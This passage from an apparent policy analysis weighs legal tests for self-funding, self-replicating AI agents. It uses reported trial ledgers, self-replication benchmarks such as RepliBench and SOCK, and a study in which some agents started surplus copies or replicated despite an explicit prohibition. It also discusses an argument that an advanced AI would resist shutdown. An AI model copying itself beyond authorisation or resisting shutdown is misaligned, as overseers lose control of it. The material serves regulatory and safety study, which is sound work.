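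However, if strangers had paid about a quarter of those bills, the fraud would have covered the costs of all seven agents. The agents would have passed a break-even test, since such a test should count criminal proceeds. None of the honest businesses came as close to breaking even, which is a reason to be careful about inferring from their losses that no agent could support itself.

### Agents that ask for help

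In the summer of 2026, the news site Futurism received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents on a platform called iLands. Most asked for payment for articles or other services of doubtful value. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, quotes an agent called Yun, which had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 from outside the platform. Its service listing had received no orders in 26 days. Yun's email called looking for work "a survival mechanic" because every action used some of its token budget.

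Yun fails on the narrow reading. On the broad reading, the result would depend on whether Yun earned anything inside the platform, and whether that money came from real customers or from iLands itself. Even if Futurism had sent the $20, the money would have covered less than a day of running at about a dollar an hour, the low operating cost that Qu and colleagues cite for one model. A payment made out of pity would also be a gift, even if the agent delivered an article in return.

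The agents on Conway Cloud, where Automaton buys its computing, face a similar limit. Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent* gives an account in the voice of one of them, Fortune Cat. The agent had run for more than 230 hours, had about $7.61 left and had started 371 short-lived worker agents, none still running. The article has a section on "revenue models that actually work", but it gives no revenue figures and ends with a request for tips.

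An auditor couldn't calculate a surplus from the $7.61 without knowing Fortune Cat's opening balance and any deposits its creator made. Even full accounts for one agent couldn't show what share of automatons earn anything.

By contrast, Truth Terminal, the chatbot that received $50,000 in Bitcoin from Marc Andreessen, got its wealth largely from gifts and tokens, so it could look highly profitable on the broad reading without selling anything. If its running costs were the same as the invented agent's, Andreessen's gift alone would cover them for almost three and a half years. Like the donor-funded agent, it could pass the combined test while failing the break-even test.

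### Two small public experiments

The most successful of the real trials began in February 2026, when a developer gave an agent called Earendel $50 and told it to earn enough for a $750 computer. *I gave my AI agent $50*, the developer's account, reports $880 in revenue after seven days, from 26 paid sales of prompt collections. The agent wrote the prompts, designed the files and built a website. The developer set up the system, clicked buttons the agent couldn't, approved its posts on X and promoted the project on Reddit.

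The account leaves out inference costs, which could change the result. A $200 monthly subscription like Bob's comes to about $47 a week, which Earendel would have covered easily. If Earendel had done as much work as Bob's agent and paid by the token, the bill would have been about $4,900.

The period matters almost as much. After five days, Earendel had made little more than $25, so it would have failed even with the subscription. Nearly all the money arrived in the last two days, including one sale of $150. The owner thought people were "voting for the experiment", since many paid more than the asking price and some paid for a free product. The buyers were strangers, so the narrow reading counts their purchases, but this kind of goodwill is hard to repeat, and sixteen copies of Earendel, each asking for help to buy a computer, would probably have had much less success.

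An agent called Tally aims to make $10,000 in 60 days. According to Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, Tally's owner opened the accounts and supplied a $100 prepaid card. The agent sells a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. By the end of the second day, it had had 24 visitors, earned nothing and spent nothing.

Tally's spending of zero cannot be its full cost, because it runs several times a day and each session uses inference that someone else must be paying for. On the broad reading, Tally still passes, since zero revenue is at least as large as zero spending. Any agent that did nothing while its owner paid its bills would therefore satisfy Qu and colleagues' inequality. A statute could avoid this by requiring some revenue and counting the owner's payments as costs.

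### The ledgers together

A dash in the table means that the published figures cited here leave a gap.

| Agent or trial | Period | Revenue | Costs counted | Costs left out or unclear | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Spring 2025 | — | Mainly stock | Inference, staff help | Fails | Fails |
| Project Vend, second phase | Later in 2025 | — | Mainly stock | Inference, staff help | Passes in most later weeks | Fails |
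| Mona's café | April to November 2026 | $5,700 in the first month | Over $16,000 in the first month | Size of the token bill | Fails | Fails |
| Andon Market | April to September 2026 | — | $40,000 more than revenue | Share spent on set-up | Fails | Fails |
| Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Sol | One simulated year | $13,928 simulated gain after costs | Stock, fees, inference | None that would change the result | Passes | Fails by $104 |
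| MMM-Bench, 15 businesses | 77 hours | $698 | About $3,440 | Inference, if not included | Fails | Fails |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | 72 hours | $0 | About $3,160 | Computers | Fails | Fails |
| Yun on iLands | 26 days | $0 from outside | — | Inference, hosting | Cannot tell | Fails |
| Fortune Cat | Over 230 hours | — | — | Everything except the final balance | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
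| Earendel | 7 days | $880 | — | Inference, owner's help | Passes | Depends on the price of inference |
| Running Unattended | 2 days | $0 | $0 | Inference | Passes at zero | Fails |

The choice of reading changes or could change the verdict in four of the eleven rows: the later Project Vend, Vending-Bench, Earendel and Running Unattended. Five rows fail under either reading, and the other two lack the figures for a full comparison. Accounting choices therefore often affect the verdict, but mainly where the published accounts lack detail or the customers aren't real.

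Inference costs make the biggest difference to the result. Some of these costs are reported for the café, the store and the Bottleneck Labs agents, and all three clearly fail. The three real businesses that pass on the broad reading have no published inference costs. Project Vend and Earendel might have passed with those costs included, but there isn't enough information in the figures to tell.

None of these agents is known to have covered its full running costs by selling to strangers. They can already do much of what such a business requires, including building a website, taking payments and dealing with suppliers. Their main problem is a lack of customers. Cheaper inference would only partly solve this, because an agent with no sales fails the test if inference costs anything at all.

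The eleven results are not all independent, however, because Andon Labs built or helped to run six of the trials, often with similar software and the same few model families. Andon Labs sensibly restricted unsolicited messages and insisted on easy refunds, but a stray agent might follow neither rule.

### Which agents people write about

Public accounts are a poor sample of all agents because they favor strange failures, such as a café manager that orders thousands of gloves, and favor successes even more. Publicity can also create the success by attracting buyers, as it did for Earendel. An agent that loses $40 on a website gets little attention. Tally's log includes a rare example, another AI business that was still at $0 after about 200 days.

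Reports on the same business can also conflict. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared three days after Landymore's article, whose headline described the café as heading out of business. A café can have encouraging sales while using up its budget, so an auditor couldn't tell from either headline whether it covered its costs.

Founders' statements are not always reliable either. In April, Axel Backlund of Andon Labs was already speaking of a profit at the San Francisco store (Pena, 2026, *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*). At about the same time, KTVU reported that Luna predicted it would become profitable within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. By September, the store had lost 40% of its starting money.

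The sample probably leaves out some profitable agents too. Someone whose trading or translation agent makes a steady income has little reason to publish its methods for competitors to copy, and someone running a successful phishing agent has even more reason to keep it secret. The public record is therefore decent evidence that ordinary attempts tend to lose money, but weak evidence that no agent breaks even. To get a better estimate, a regulator would have to choose its sample of agents before knowing how they had performed.

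### Freelance work and a forecast

Tests of paid work avoid some of this bias, because the researchers choose the jobs in advance. The Remote Labor Index gives agents complete freelance projects, such as 3D animation and architectural design. In the 2025 results that Qu and colleagues cite, the agent Manus completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. That figure is out of date, since it predates the models in the 2026 trials.

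More recent tests still show a gap between benchmark scores and finished work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. A freelance customer might accept worse work at a lower price, so this result does not rule out profitable agents.

A success rate matters to a break-even test because the agent pays for its failures. If customers pay only for acceptable work, an agent with success rate $p$, price $v$ per job and cost $c$ per attempt covers its inference when

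$$p v \geq c.$$

At a success rate of 2.5%, an agent doing $100 jobs can spend only $2.50 on inference per attempt without losing money, compared with $50 at a success rate of 50%. The agent also needs enough customers willing to put up with the failures.

A forecast from February 2026 uses this relationship between reliability and cost to estimate when agents could support themselves. It starts from METR's measurements of how long a task an agent can complete. Let $T$ be the task length, in hours of human work, at which an agent succeeds half the time. The forecast puts the chance of completing a task of length $t$ at

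$$P = 2^{-(t/T)^{0.7}}.$$

The exponent is below one because an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes somewhat less likely to fail in each later hour. The forecast assumes that $T$ was about five hours in February 2026 and doubles every seven months. It also assumes that starting a freelance business, with a website, clients and a way to take payments, takes 160 hours of human work.

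| Date | $T$ | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 10 hours | 0.8% | 8% |
| April 2027 | 20 hours | 5% | 41% |
| November 2027 | 40 hours | 16% | 83% |
| June 2028 | 80 hours | 32% | 98% |
| January 2029 | 160 hours | 50% | 99.9% |

On this basis, self-sustaining agents become plausible in late 2027. If $T$ doubled every 14 months instead, it would not reach 40 hours until August 2029.

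The chance of success in ten attempts also depends on whether the attempts are independent. An agent that fails because it made a careless mistake may succeed next time, but one that fails because a bank asks for identity documents will probably fail all ten times. At the forecast's late 2027 figures of 80 steps per hour and $0.50 per step, a full 160-hour attempt would cost $6,400 and ten could cost up to $64,000, so the agent would need a sponsor or considerable savings before it could become self-funding.

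The forecast then assumes that the agent works with an AI checker and that they sell week-long jobs for $6,000 each. The agent gets half the jobs right, and the checker catches 45% of the failures, so about 64% of the work they deliver is correct. With delivery costs of about $1,000 per job, the pair would eventually make about $237,000 a month.

That profit requires roughly 60 sales a month, to clients who keep coming back even though more than a third of the work is bad. The MMM-Bench businesses made 12 sales in total, at an average of $58. Competitors could buy the same models and offer the same service, which would push the $6,000 price down. The forecast is more persuasive about when an agent could complete the work than about how much customers would pay for it.

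## Comparing the test with counting copies

Fortune Cat's published figures don't show whether it covered its costs. Counting its copies looks easier, but the result would depend on whether the law counted every copy created, including its 371 short-lived workers, or only copies in existence, which would leave just Fortune Cat itself.

A copy-count test is a legal test based on how many copies of an agent exist. It needs no financial records, and it directly measures what makes an agent hard to shut down. The drafter still has to define "copy", and the definition can change the count by a factor of thousands.

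### One deployment, six counts

Suppose the complaint-answering company from the first section uses a model that anyone can download. It keeps the weights on 40 servers and two backup disks. On a busy morning, each server runs one process (a running program) that produces the model's output. The agent program runs in 500 containers, sealed packages that each hold a program and the software it needs. Each container handles ten conversations, and each conversation starts three sub-agents to look up orders, check the refund policy and draft a reply.

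| What counts as a copy | Monday, 10 a.m. | Tuesday, 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| A model | 1 | 1 |
| A weight file | 42 | 42 |
| A running model process | 40 | 4 |
| A container with the agent program | 500 | 10 |
| A conversation | 5,000 | 100 |
| A conversation or a sub-agent | 20,000 | 400 |

If the company bought inference from a provider instead, it would have no weight files or model processes of its own, but the last three counts would stay the same. *How to Count AIs* notes that even a single conversation can move between many chips in different parts of the world. It also points out that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires developers to assess the risk of a model evading control, but doesn't specify how to attribute the evasion when a system spans millions of instances.

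Counting weight files would miss the kind of copying that is easiest today. An OpenClaw agent copies only its text files, not the model, and *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that uploading them, even with the agent's history, would take about a second. A law that counted text files instead would treat an owner's backup as a copy. Counting installations of the program would be no better, since OpenClaw's code had about 51,000 forks (separately kept versions) in March 2026, and most of the people keeping them had no connection to each other.

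The most useful definition of a copy so far is a separately running instance that can carry on if the original stops. On Monday morning this probably means the 500 containers, because any one of them can fail without stopping the others. But they all depend on the 40 model processes, and everything depends on the company's hosting account, so closing that one account would stop the whole service. If we count the accounts that must be closed to stop an agent, the company has one copy and a hobbyist's agent on ten unrelated cloud accounts has ten. This fits the purpose of the law much better than counting containers, but the number then depends on who is trying to stop the agent. The hobbyist can close all ten accounts in an afternoon, while a police force may need ten court orders.

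*How to Count AIs* draws the boundaries differently because it is concerned with deterrence. It imagines identical twins, Anna and Betty, and supposes that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to treat them as one agent. The paper proposes a legal entity that would have its own property and be owned by humans but run by AIs. It expects the AIs in charge to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since any others might waste the money. The boundaries would therefore follow control of resources, much as the accounts of a lineage do. Shared goals matter less for shutting agents down, because fifty copies take fifty machines to run even if their goals all differ.

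### How researchers measure replication

Researchers also define replication differently, some much more strictly than others. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a study from Fudan University, requires "a running, separated copy" with the same functions as the original. The copy must include the model and keep working if the original stops. The study mostly left out models available only through a provider, because the provider could stop both the original and the copy by turning off one server.

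Each system had to get access to a second container, transfer its files, and start the model and the agent program there. A trial succeeded if the new agent answered a greeting. Each system had ten trials. Of the 32 systems, 11 succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded in 70% of its trials. Some of the successful models were small enough to run on a personal computer.

By this definition, the invented agent never copies itself, because it buys inference from a provider. Its 16 instances at the end of the first year would count as zero copies. The definition is lenient about where a copy runs, however. Both containers in the experiment ran on the same physical server, so unplugging it would have stopped the original and the copy. The second container was free, and the researchers gave each system the login details, so the trials provide no evidence about whether a copy could pay for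 its own server.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) included money in its benchmark, *RepliBench*. The paper, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into four domains: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a protected system, installing a copy on new computers, and staying there for a long time. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families. When AISI published it in April 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine families. Models could rent servers, but they failed a simulated identity check of the kind that banks use.

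According to AISI's blog post *RepliBench*, a model that cannot do all of the benchmark's tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, but a model that can do each one separately might still fail to combine them. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They remained weaker at installing copies and keeping them running than at obtaining money and computing.

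*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) uses two scales, one for how far a system can copy itself and one for how well the result persists.

| Level | Replication | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies a file in its own folder | Ends with the program that started it |
| 1 | Starts another process on the same machine | Runs hidden in the background |
| 2 | Copies itself to a neighbouring container or virtual machine | Restarts on a schedule |
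| 3 | Copies itself to a remote machine | Becomes part of the system and restarts automatically |
| 4 | Spreads across a network | Is built into the core of the operating system |
| 5 | Manages copies across many systems | Is built into the hardware or the layer just above it |

Ordinary cloud services already score around level 3 on such a scale, which is a problem for a drafter who wants to set the legal threshold there. Hosting software routinely starts containers on remote machines and restarts them when they fail, so the complaint-answering company would score about as high as an agent that had just escaped to a rented server. The levels measure technique, and legitimate software uses many of the same techniques.

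The benchmark's overall score would be an even worse legal threshold, because it also rewards speed, economy and avoiding notice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two of the five tasks and got the same score as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but scored about a seventh as much. Across eight models, 26 of the 40 attempts succeeded, none of them above level 2 on either scale. Raizada and colleagues did not test whether models could acquire money and computing, although they consider this central to persistence at higher levels.

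Later work has gone beyond these separate skills. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Palisade Research reported in May 2026 that AI agents had replicated from end to end in a test environment. In October, Zhou and Freeman reported end-to-end replication by GLM-5.2 and stronger models in simplified tests.

The 2025 results are therefore out of date as a guide to what the best models can do. They also suggest that the ability to replicate is becoming a poor legal threshold. A rule based on that ability would once have covered few systems, but it would now cover a growing number of capable models, including ones that only answer complaints, so a count of actual copies is more informative.

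### What counts as approval

The approval test is whether a responsible human authorised each act of copying. It seems to avoid the counting problem, because one unauthorised copy is enough to break the rule. But a human may know little about what they have approved. *How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030, in which a phone app offers to improve someone's internet connection. The phone's owner taps "Yes", and the agent starts 17 copies of itself. The owner approved a faster connection, but it is doubtful that this amounts to approving 17 copies.

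In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested agents under an instruction of this sort. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of machines managed together, and was told to take "appropriate measures" if requests piled up. The instruction didn't mention copying. Nearly every agent reported in the main paper started more instances of itself in most of its trials.

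The agents stopped replicating at different points. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 2.5 72B both replicated in all ten trials. Claude started 20 replicas in total and never exceeded the number needed, while Qwen started 66 and exceeded it every time. GPT-4o exceeded it only once but, judging by its total of 38, started about 20 replicas in that trial. In a second task, where an automated process kept shutting instances down, Claude Sonnet 4 made too many replicas in 90% of trials and Qwen 2.5 72B in none.

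An operator who gave this instruction probably expected some scaling, so it seems reasonable to treat the replicas that the service needed as approved. It is harder to decide whether the surplus replicas were approved. If they were, Qwen's operator unknowingly approved an unlimited number, and if they were not, the operator may have broken the law by choosing the wrong model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which summarises the experiment, adds that larger models within a family showed a higher risk, so an operator could keep the same instruction, upgrade the model and get more copies.

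An explicit prohibition makes the legal question easier. When Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to consume any of the cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating completely, and o4-mini replicated in 20% of trials instead of 90%. Qwen3 32B still did so in 90% of trials when it ran without a reasoning step. Nobody could say that its operator had approved those copies. (The paper's text says that the Claude models all complied, but its results have Claude Sonnet 4 replicating in every trial.)

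The law could fix this by accepting standing approvals only if they have limits. This would work well for most businesses, but the law would again have to define a copy. For example, the complaint-answering company could authorise up to 500 copies on one hosting account until the end of December. On Monday morning, it would be within that limit if the law counts containers, but 19,500 over it if the law counts conversations and sub-agents.

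Requiring a separate approval for each copy has the same problem and would also be expensive to staff. At ten seconds each, approving 500 containers would take about an hour and 20 minutes, and approving 20,000 conversations and sub-agents would take more than 55 hours. A person doing that job would soon stop reading the requests.

Approvals can also pass from one copy to the next. In an example from *Personality Self-Replicators*, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to a cloud host, and it does so while she sleeps. Alice has clearly approved that copy. But suppose BobClaw also copies its history, including her instruction, and the new instance obeys it. Alice wanted two agents and now has three, and the third will probably make a fourth. The law should treat an approval as used up once the agent has made the copy it was for, unless the person has plainly said otherwise.

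### The tests side by side

All three tests depend on a definition that people can argue about, but they need different evidence and fail in different ways.

| | Break-even test | Copy-count test | Approval test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of definition | Needs rules for revenue, costs and period | Needs a definition of a copy | Needs a definition of approval, and often of a copy too |
| Evidence needed | Financial records from several companies | Hosting logs, or a search for machines | A record of who authorised what |
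| Speed of a verdict | Months | Minutes, if someone can see the copies | Minutes, if the record exists |
| Cost of compliance | Separate accounts for each lineage | Small, unless the limit covers ordinary services | Small for standing approvals, very large for one per copy |
| Ease of avoidance | Spend or hide the surplus | Run fewer, larger instances, or divide them among owners | Issue a very broad approval |

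The break-even test has the longest list of definitions, but most of them have some precedent in accounting. An accountant who has never seen an AI agent would still know how to record a hosting invoice. Counting copies has no comparable precedent, so two engineers could honestly report 40 and 20,000 copies of the same service.

When a company has one hosting account, the evidence for a count is excellent because the hosting software already logs every container it starts. The authority would have to find a stray agent's machines itself and could never be sure it had found them all, so its count would be only a minimum. A minimum can still be enough, because an authority that has found ten copies can apply a limit of ten without finding any more.

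Counting is also easy to manipulate. An operator could replace 50 small instances with one large one that did the same work, or run nine copies under each of six names. The operator could also store an agent's files in a thousand places and start them only when needed. A law that counted running instances would miss these dormant copies, even though each could be working within minutes. Using one large instance at least makes the agent easier to shut down, so permitting it would do little harm. To prevent the other two methods, the law would need rules on common control and stored copies.

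How quickly the authority can act depends on what it is waiting for. Suppose it knows about the hypothetical agent from the first day, and each instance saves money for its own copies, so the number of instances doubles every three months. The agent's owner never approves individual copies, and an audit of three months of accounts takes another three months.

| Month | Agents running | One approval per copy | Limit of ten copies | Break-even test |
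|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Covered | Not covered | Audit begins |
| 6 | 4 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 12 | 16 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 24 | About 50, where customers run out | Covered | Covered | A new test could go either way |

The strict approval test is the fastest here, and the break-even test gives a result six months before the count does. Lowering the limit to two copies would make the count as fast as the approval test, but the lower limit would also cover any business that keeps a spare server. The last row is the hardest case for the break-even test, because one bad quarter would put the lineage below the threshold when it is largest, while the count would still cover it.

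### Five systems, three tests

The tests disagree more when the systems differ. The table uses a simple version of each test: a break-even test that counts free and stolen resources as costs at market price, a limit of ten running instances, and an approval test read in two ways. The second column shows the answer a perfect test would give. All five systems are hypothetical. The owners of the sponsored agent and the lineage each gave one general instruction to spread. Nobody authorised the agent on stolen machines, and that agent earns nothing.

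| System | Would it run and spread without its owner? | Break-even | Ten copies | Approval, standing instructions count | Approval, one per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial chatbot service | No | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Profitable single trading bot | It would run but not spread | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Sponsored agent with 12 copies | No | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
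| Agent on 200 stolen machines | Yes | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Self-funding lineage with 16 copies | Yes | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

A bare break-even test would wrongly classify the chatbot service as self-funding. If 100,000 subscribers each pay $20 a month and the service costs $1.4 million a month to run, it has a monthly surplus of $600,000. But the company collects the money and pays the bills, so the test must exclude income that the owner has to handle. A copy count can be corrected in a similar way only if it counts the accounts that someone would have to close instead of containers.

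Counting copies works better for the trading bot. A bot that makes $2,000 a month and costs $150 to run can cover its own costs, but it has no copies and no instruction to make any. The break-even test still applies to it, at least if the bot controls its own money.

The break-even test correctly finds that the sponsored agent does not fund itself, but it may understate the risk. The 12 copies will stop when the sponsor stops paying, but until then they can send spam or run scams like any others. The sponsor may not know that there are 12, which a count would reveal. A count would also cover a researcher running 12 agents in an experiment, so the authority would need another way to distinguish the two cases.

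The worst error in the table is for the agent on stolen machines, which looks like the least self-sufficient of the five systems because of imputed costs. Automatically covering every agent on stolen computing would fix the result, but that rule would not depend on whether the agent breaks even. The approval test handles this case well only because nobody authorised the copying. Outside experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI spreading by itself, and a criminal would approve every copy. The approval that matters is the machine owners', which computer-crime law already requires.

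The lenient approval test does not cover the self-funding lineage, because it still counts the one instruction the owner gave a year ago as approval. The owner may since have lost interest, while the copies keep earning and spreading. The strict version covers the lineage, but it produces the same result as the ten-copy limit in all five cases, including the wrong result for the chatbot. Much of the approval test's value therefore depends on what the law accepts as a standing instruction. If standing instructions expired unless renewed, the test would cover the lineage soon after its owner left, and a chatbot company could stay exempt by renewing its instruction once a year.

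The count could also be made more accurate by including only copies that no accountable person can switch off. The counts for the chatbot, the trading bot and the sponsored agent would all drop to zero if their owners still had the passwords. The count for the agent on stolen machines would stay at 200, and the lineage's would stay at 16 if its owner had lost control. This gives the right answer in all five cases, but investigators would have to find out who can stop each copy, which is harder than reading a hosting log.

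Even this version cannot identify an agent before it spreads. Just before the hypothetical agent buys its first copy, there is one instance of it and one of the trading bot, and neither has been copied, so an approval test has nothing to examine. The break-even test can apply at that point, but it covers both agents, because a surplus doesn't show how an agent will spend the money.

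## Ways of writing the test into a law

Much depends on what the law does once an agent has a surplus. A legislature could forbid self-funding agents, make somebody answer for them, treat the surplus as evidence of replication, or combine it with other conditions. All of these would need a definition, and one sentence can hold most of the choices from earlier sections:

> An agent breaks even in a calendar quarter if its lineage's income at least covered the lineage's running costs. Income includes only money that the lineage received from outsiders and could spend without a sponsor. Running costs include the price of the cheapest adequate replacement for anything a sponsor supplied.

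A second sentence would extend the definition to any agent that runs on stolen computing power. The complaint-answering company stays outside the definition because it collects and spends the money itself.

### A ban

> No person may operate an agent that breaks even.

The ban applies to whoever runs the agent. A prosecutor would have to prove who that was, what the agent earned and what it cost to run. Among lawful businesses, small automated ones are most at risk. The owner of the tide-table bot would commit an offence if the bot handled its own money, and so would the owner of a profitable trading bot. They could comply by taking control of the bot's wallet, which would be an improvement, but they could also comply by wasting the surplus.

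Luck is a bigger problem, because an agent that loses money on average can still break even in one good quarter. Its owner would then have committed an offence without doing anything differently, and couldn't have known until the quarter ended. The ban also does little about an agent that someone released and forgot, since that person may no longer "operate" it in any ordinary sense.

### A duty to register and keep control

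> Within 30 days after a quarter in which an agent broke even, its operator must register it, name a person who accepts responsibility for it, and keep a working means of stopping every copy.

This rule also binds the operator, but the authority needs to prove only that the agent broke even and that the operator failed to do one of the three things. The same small businesses would have to comply, but compliance would take only a form and an occasional check that the off switch works, which is tolerable even for an owner whose agent had one lucky quarter.

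Break-even is too late, however, for the duty to keep a shutdown route to begin. An owner who lets an agent hold its own keys and rent its own servers may have no way to stop it by then, and a statute cannot restore lost access. The duty should therefore start when someone launches an agent that can hold money. Break-even would then trigger only the registration, a much smaller role for the test than its supporters might want.

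A similar bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make large developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). When an agent runs on a small downloadable model, the developer has no connection to the machine, so a duty on the developer would achieve little, and the duty has to fall on whoever launched the agent.

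### A presumption of dangerous replication

> A court must presume that an agent is replicating dangerously if it breaks even, unless its operator shows that a named person controls the agent's money and can stop every copy.

This clause would sit inside another law, such as one that lets a court order an emergency shutdown, and would settle who has to prove what. It would impose no duties by itself. The authority would have to prove that the agent broke even. The operator could answer by showing control, perhaps by stopping and restarting every copy in front of an inspector. Most owners of small bots could do that in minutes, but it would be much harder for lawful blockchain services whose makers deliberately left out an off switch.

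The weak point is the inference from self-funding to replication. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that let juries presume that anyone holding marijuana knew it was illegally imported. The court required substantial assurance that the presumed fact in a criminal case is more likely than not to follow from the fact the prosecution has proved. Nobody could give that assurance here, because none of the real agents in the earlier ledgers has accounts showing that it covered its full costs from sales to strangers. There are therefore no cases from which to estimate how often self-funding agents copy themselves.

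A looser standard would apply to a civil law. A drafter could also presume a fact that follows more directly from the evidence, such as that nobody controls an unregistered agent that pays its own bills.

### A combined test

> No person may release or maintain an agent that breaks even and can move or copy itself to another host without human help, if no human can stop every copy within 24 hours.

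This clause binds people who release an agent as well as those who maintain it, so abandoning the agent is no defence. It would burden almost no ordinary business. The tide-table bot can't copy itself, and the trading bot's owner has the password. Blockchain services without an off switch would risk breaking the clause only if they ran an agent that could move or copy itself. Of the five hypothetical systems in the previous section, the clause covers the two it should, the self-funding lineage and the agent on stolen machines.

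The authority has to prove three things, and the last, that nobody is able to stop the agent, is hard to prove because it is a negative. Any hosting company can stop the copy on its own machines, so a person should count as "able to stop" the agent only if they can stop every copy. Otherwise no agent would ever meet the condition. It seems fair to let the authority prove only that it looked for such a person, and then leave the operator to identify one. The agent's ability to copy itself is easier to prove, because investigators can test a seized copy in a laboratory, but that condition excludes fewer agents as models improve.

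The money condition may add little. An uncontrolled agent living on a large donation would fail the break-even test, so the clause would miss it unless the drafter also counted savings, as in the earlier twelve-month test. The clause would then exclude only uncontrolled agents that were about to run out of money, and an authority would use the accounts mainly to identify agents it can leave alone.

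### Testing a model before its release

All four clauses concern what a particular agent has done. A law could instead require a test of what a model can do, in which agents built on it get a fixed budget and a few months to support themselves. If enough of the agents broke even, the developer would have to add safeguards or delay the release.

The best argument for testing early is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A conduct test applies only after someone's agent has earned money for three months, and by then thousands of people may have the weights. The argument against testing early is that a capability rule would make everyone wait for a capable model, although most users will never build a self-funding agent with it.

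Such a trial is hard to design when successes are rare. Suppose 2% of the agents that people build on a model would support themselves. If 10,000 people launched one each, about 200 would be self-funding. But a developer who ran ten trials would have an 82% chance of seeing no successes, and one who ran 100 would still have a 13% chance. Running 100 trials of three months would cost about $1.2 million, a manageable sum, at the $133 a day that inference cost each agent in the Bottleneck Labs trial.

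When income is uneven, most of the agents that pass could do so by luck. Suppose that two of the 100 agents make $300 a month on average and the other 98 lose $300, all with the $900 monthly spread used earlier. After three months, one or two of the profitable agents would have passed, along with about 28 of the unprofitable ones. The developer could test all of these for another year, which is a long time to hold back a model, but most of the four or five that passed again would still be unprofitable on average. This example probably overstates the problem, because businesses that sell nothing, like many in the MMM-Bench trial, lose money steadily and rarely pass by luck.

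A capability trial also cannot let agents defraud real people, so fraud, the way of earning that most worries regulators, could be tested only in a simulation. And the result goes out of date, because cheaper inference can push an agent past break-even with no change to the model. A capability test would therefore need repeating for as long as people used the model, whereas a conduct test automatically uses current prices.

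### Suleyman's million-dollar test

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made an early proposal for a capability test with a budget. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with a test of entrepreneurship. An AI system would receive $100,000 and have to turn it into $1 million by finding a product, having it made and selling it online. Suleyman repeated the idea in January 2026 and specified that the system must make the money "legally", according to *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026).

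At $300 a month, the invented agent would take 250 years to make the required $900,000. It fails Suleyman's test by a wide margin, even though it is profitable and could pay its bills indefinitely. An agent with the same costs and no customers could live on the $100,000 in seed money for almost seven years. The test is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent could manage without a sponsor.

Passing doesn't show independence either, because the owner could hold the bank account and approve each payment. An agent that staked everything on a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold return would pass 10% of the time and lose everything the other 90%. The word "legally" also excludes stolen money, which a break-even test has to count.

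Suleyman was measuring something else. In a column quoted in Information Age's *A new Turing Test should see if AI can make money*, he wrote that the aim was to find out whether a machine is "capable of making a meaningful impact in the world". Growing money tenfold is decent evidence of that. But a regulator worried about stray agents needs to set a much lower threshold and look much more closely at who controls the money.

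### The case for letting AI systems own property

Some lawyers and philosophers would instead give AI systems more control of money. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for basic wrongs, because this would make people safer. In a summary for the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that corporations and states already have such rights without being human.

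Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under present law, such a system would be the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company would want to switch it off. The system could predict this and would have reason to resist, which would give people more reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

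Threatening the system with punishment adds little, since it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be shut down would also work poorly, because people could not credibly promise to honour it as AI systems grew stronger, and any gain for one side would come at the other's expense. Trade is different because both sides gain from each exchange. People might offer computing power in return for a cancer cure. If enough profitable deals lie ahead, peace becomes a better strategy than destroying the other side and losing those deals. The deals have to be enforceable, which is why Salib and Goldstein start with contract rights.

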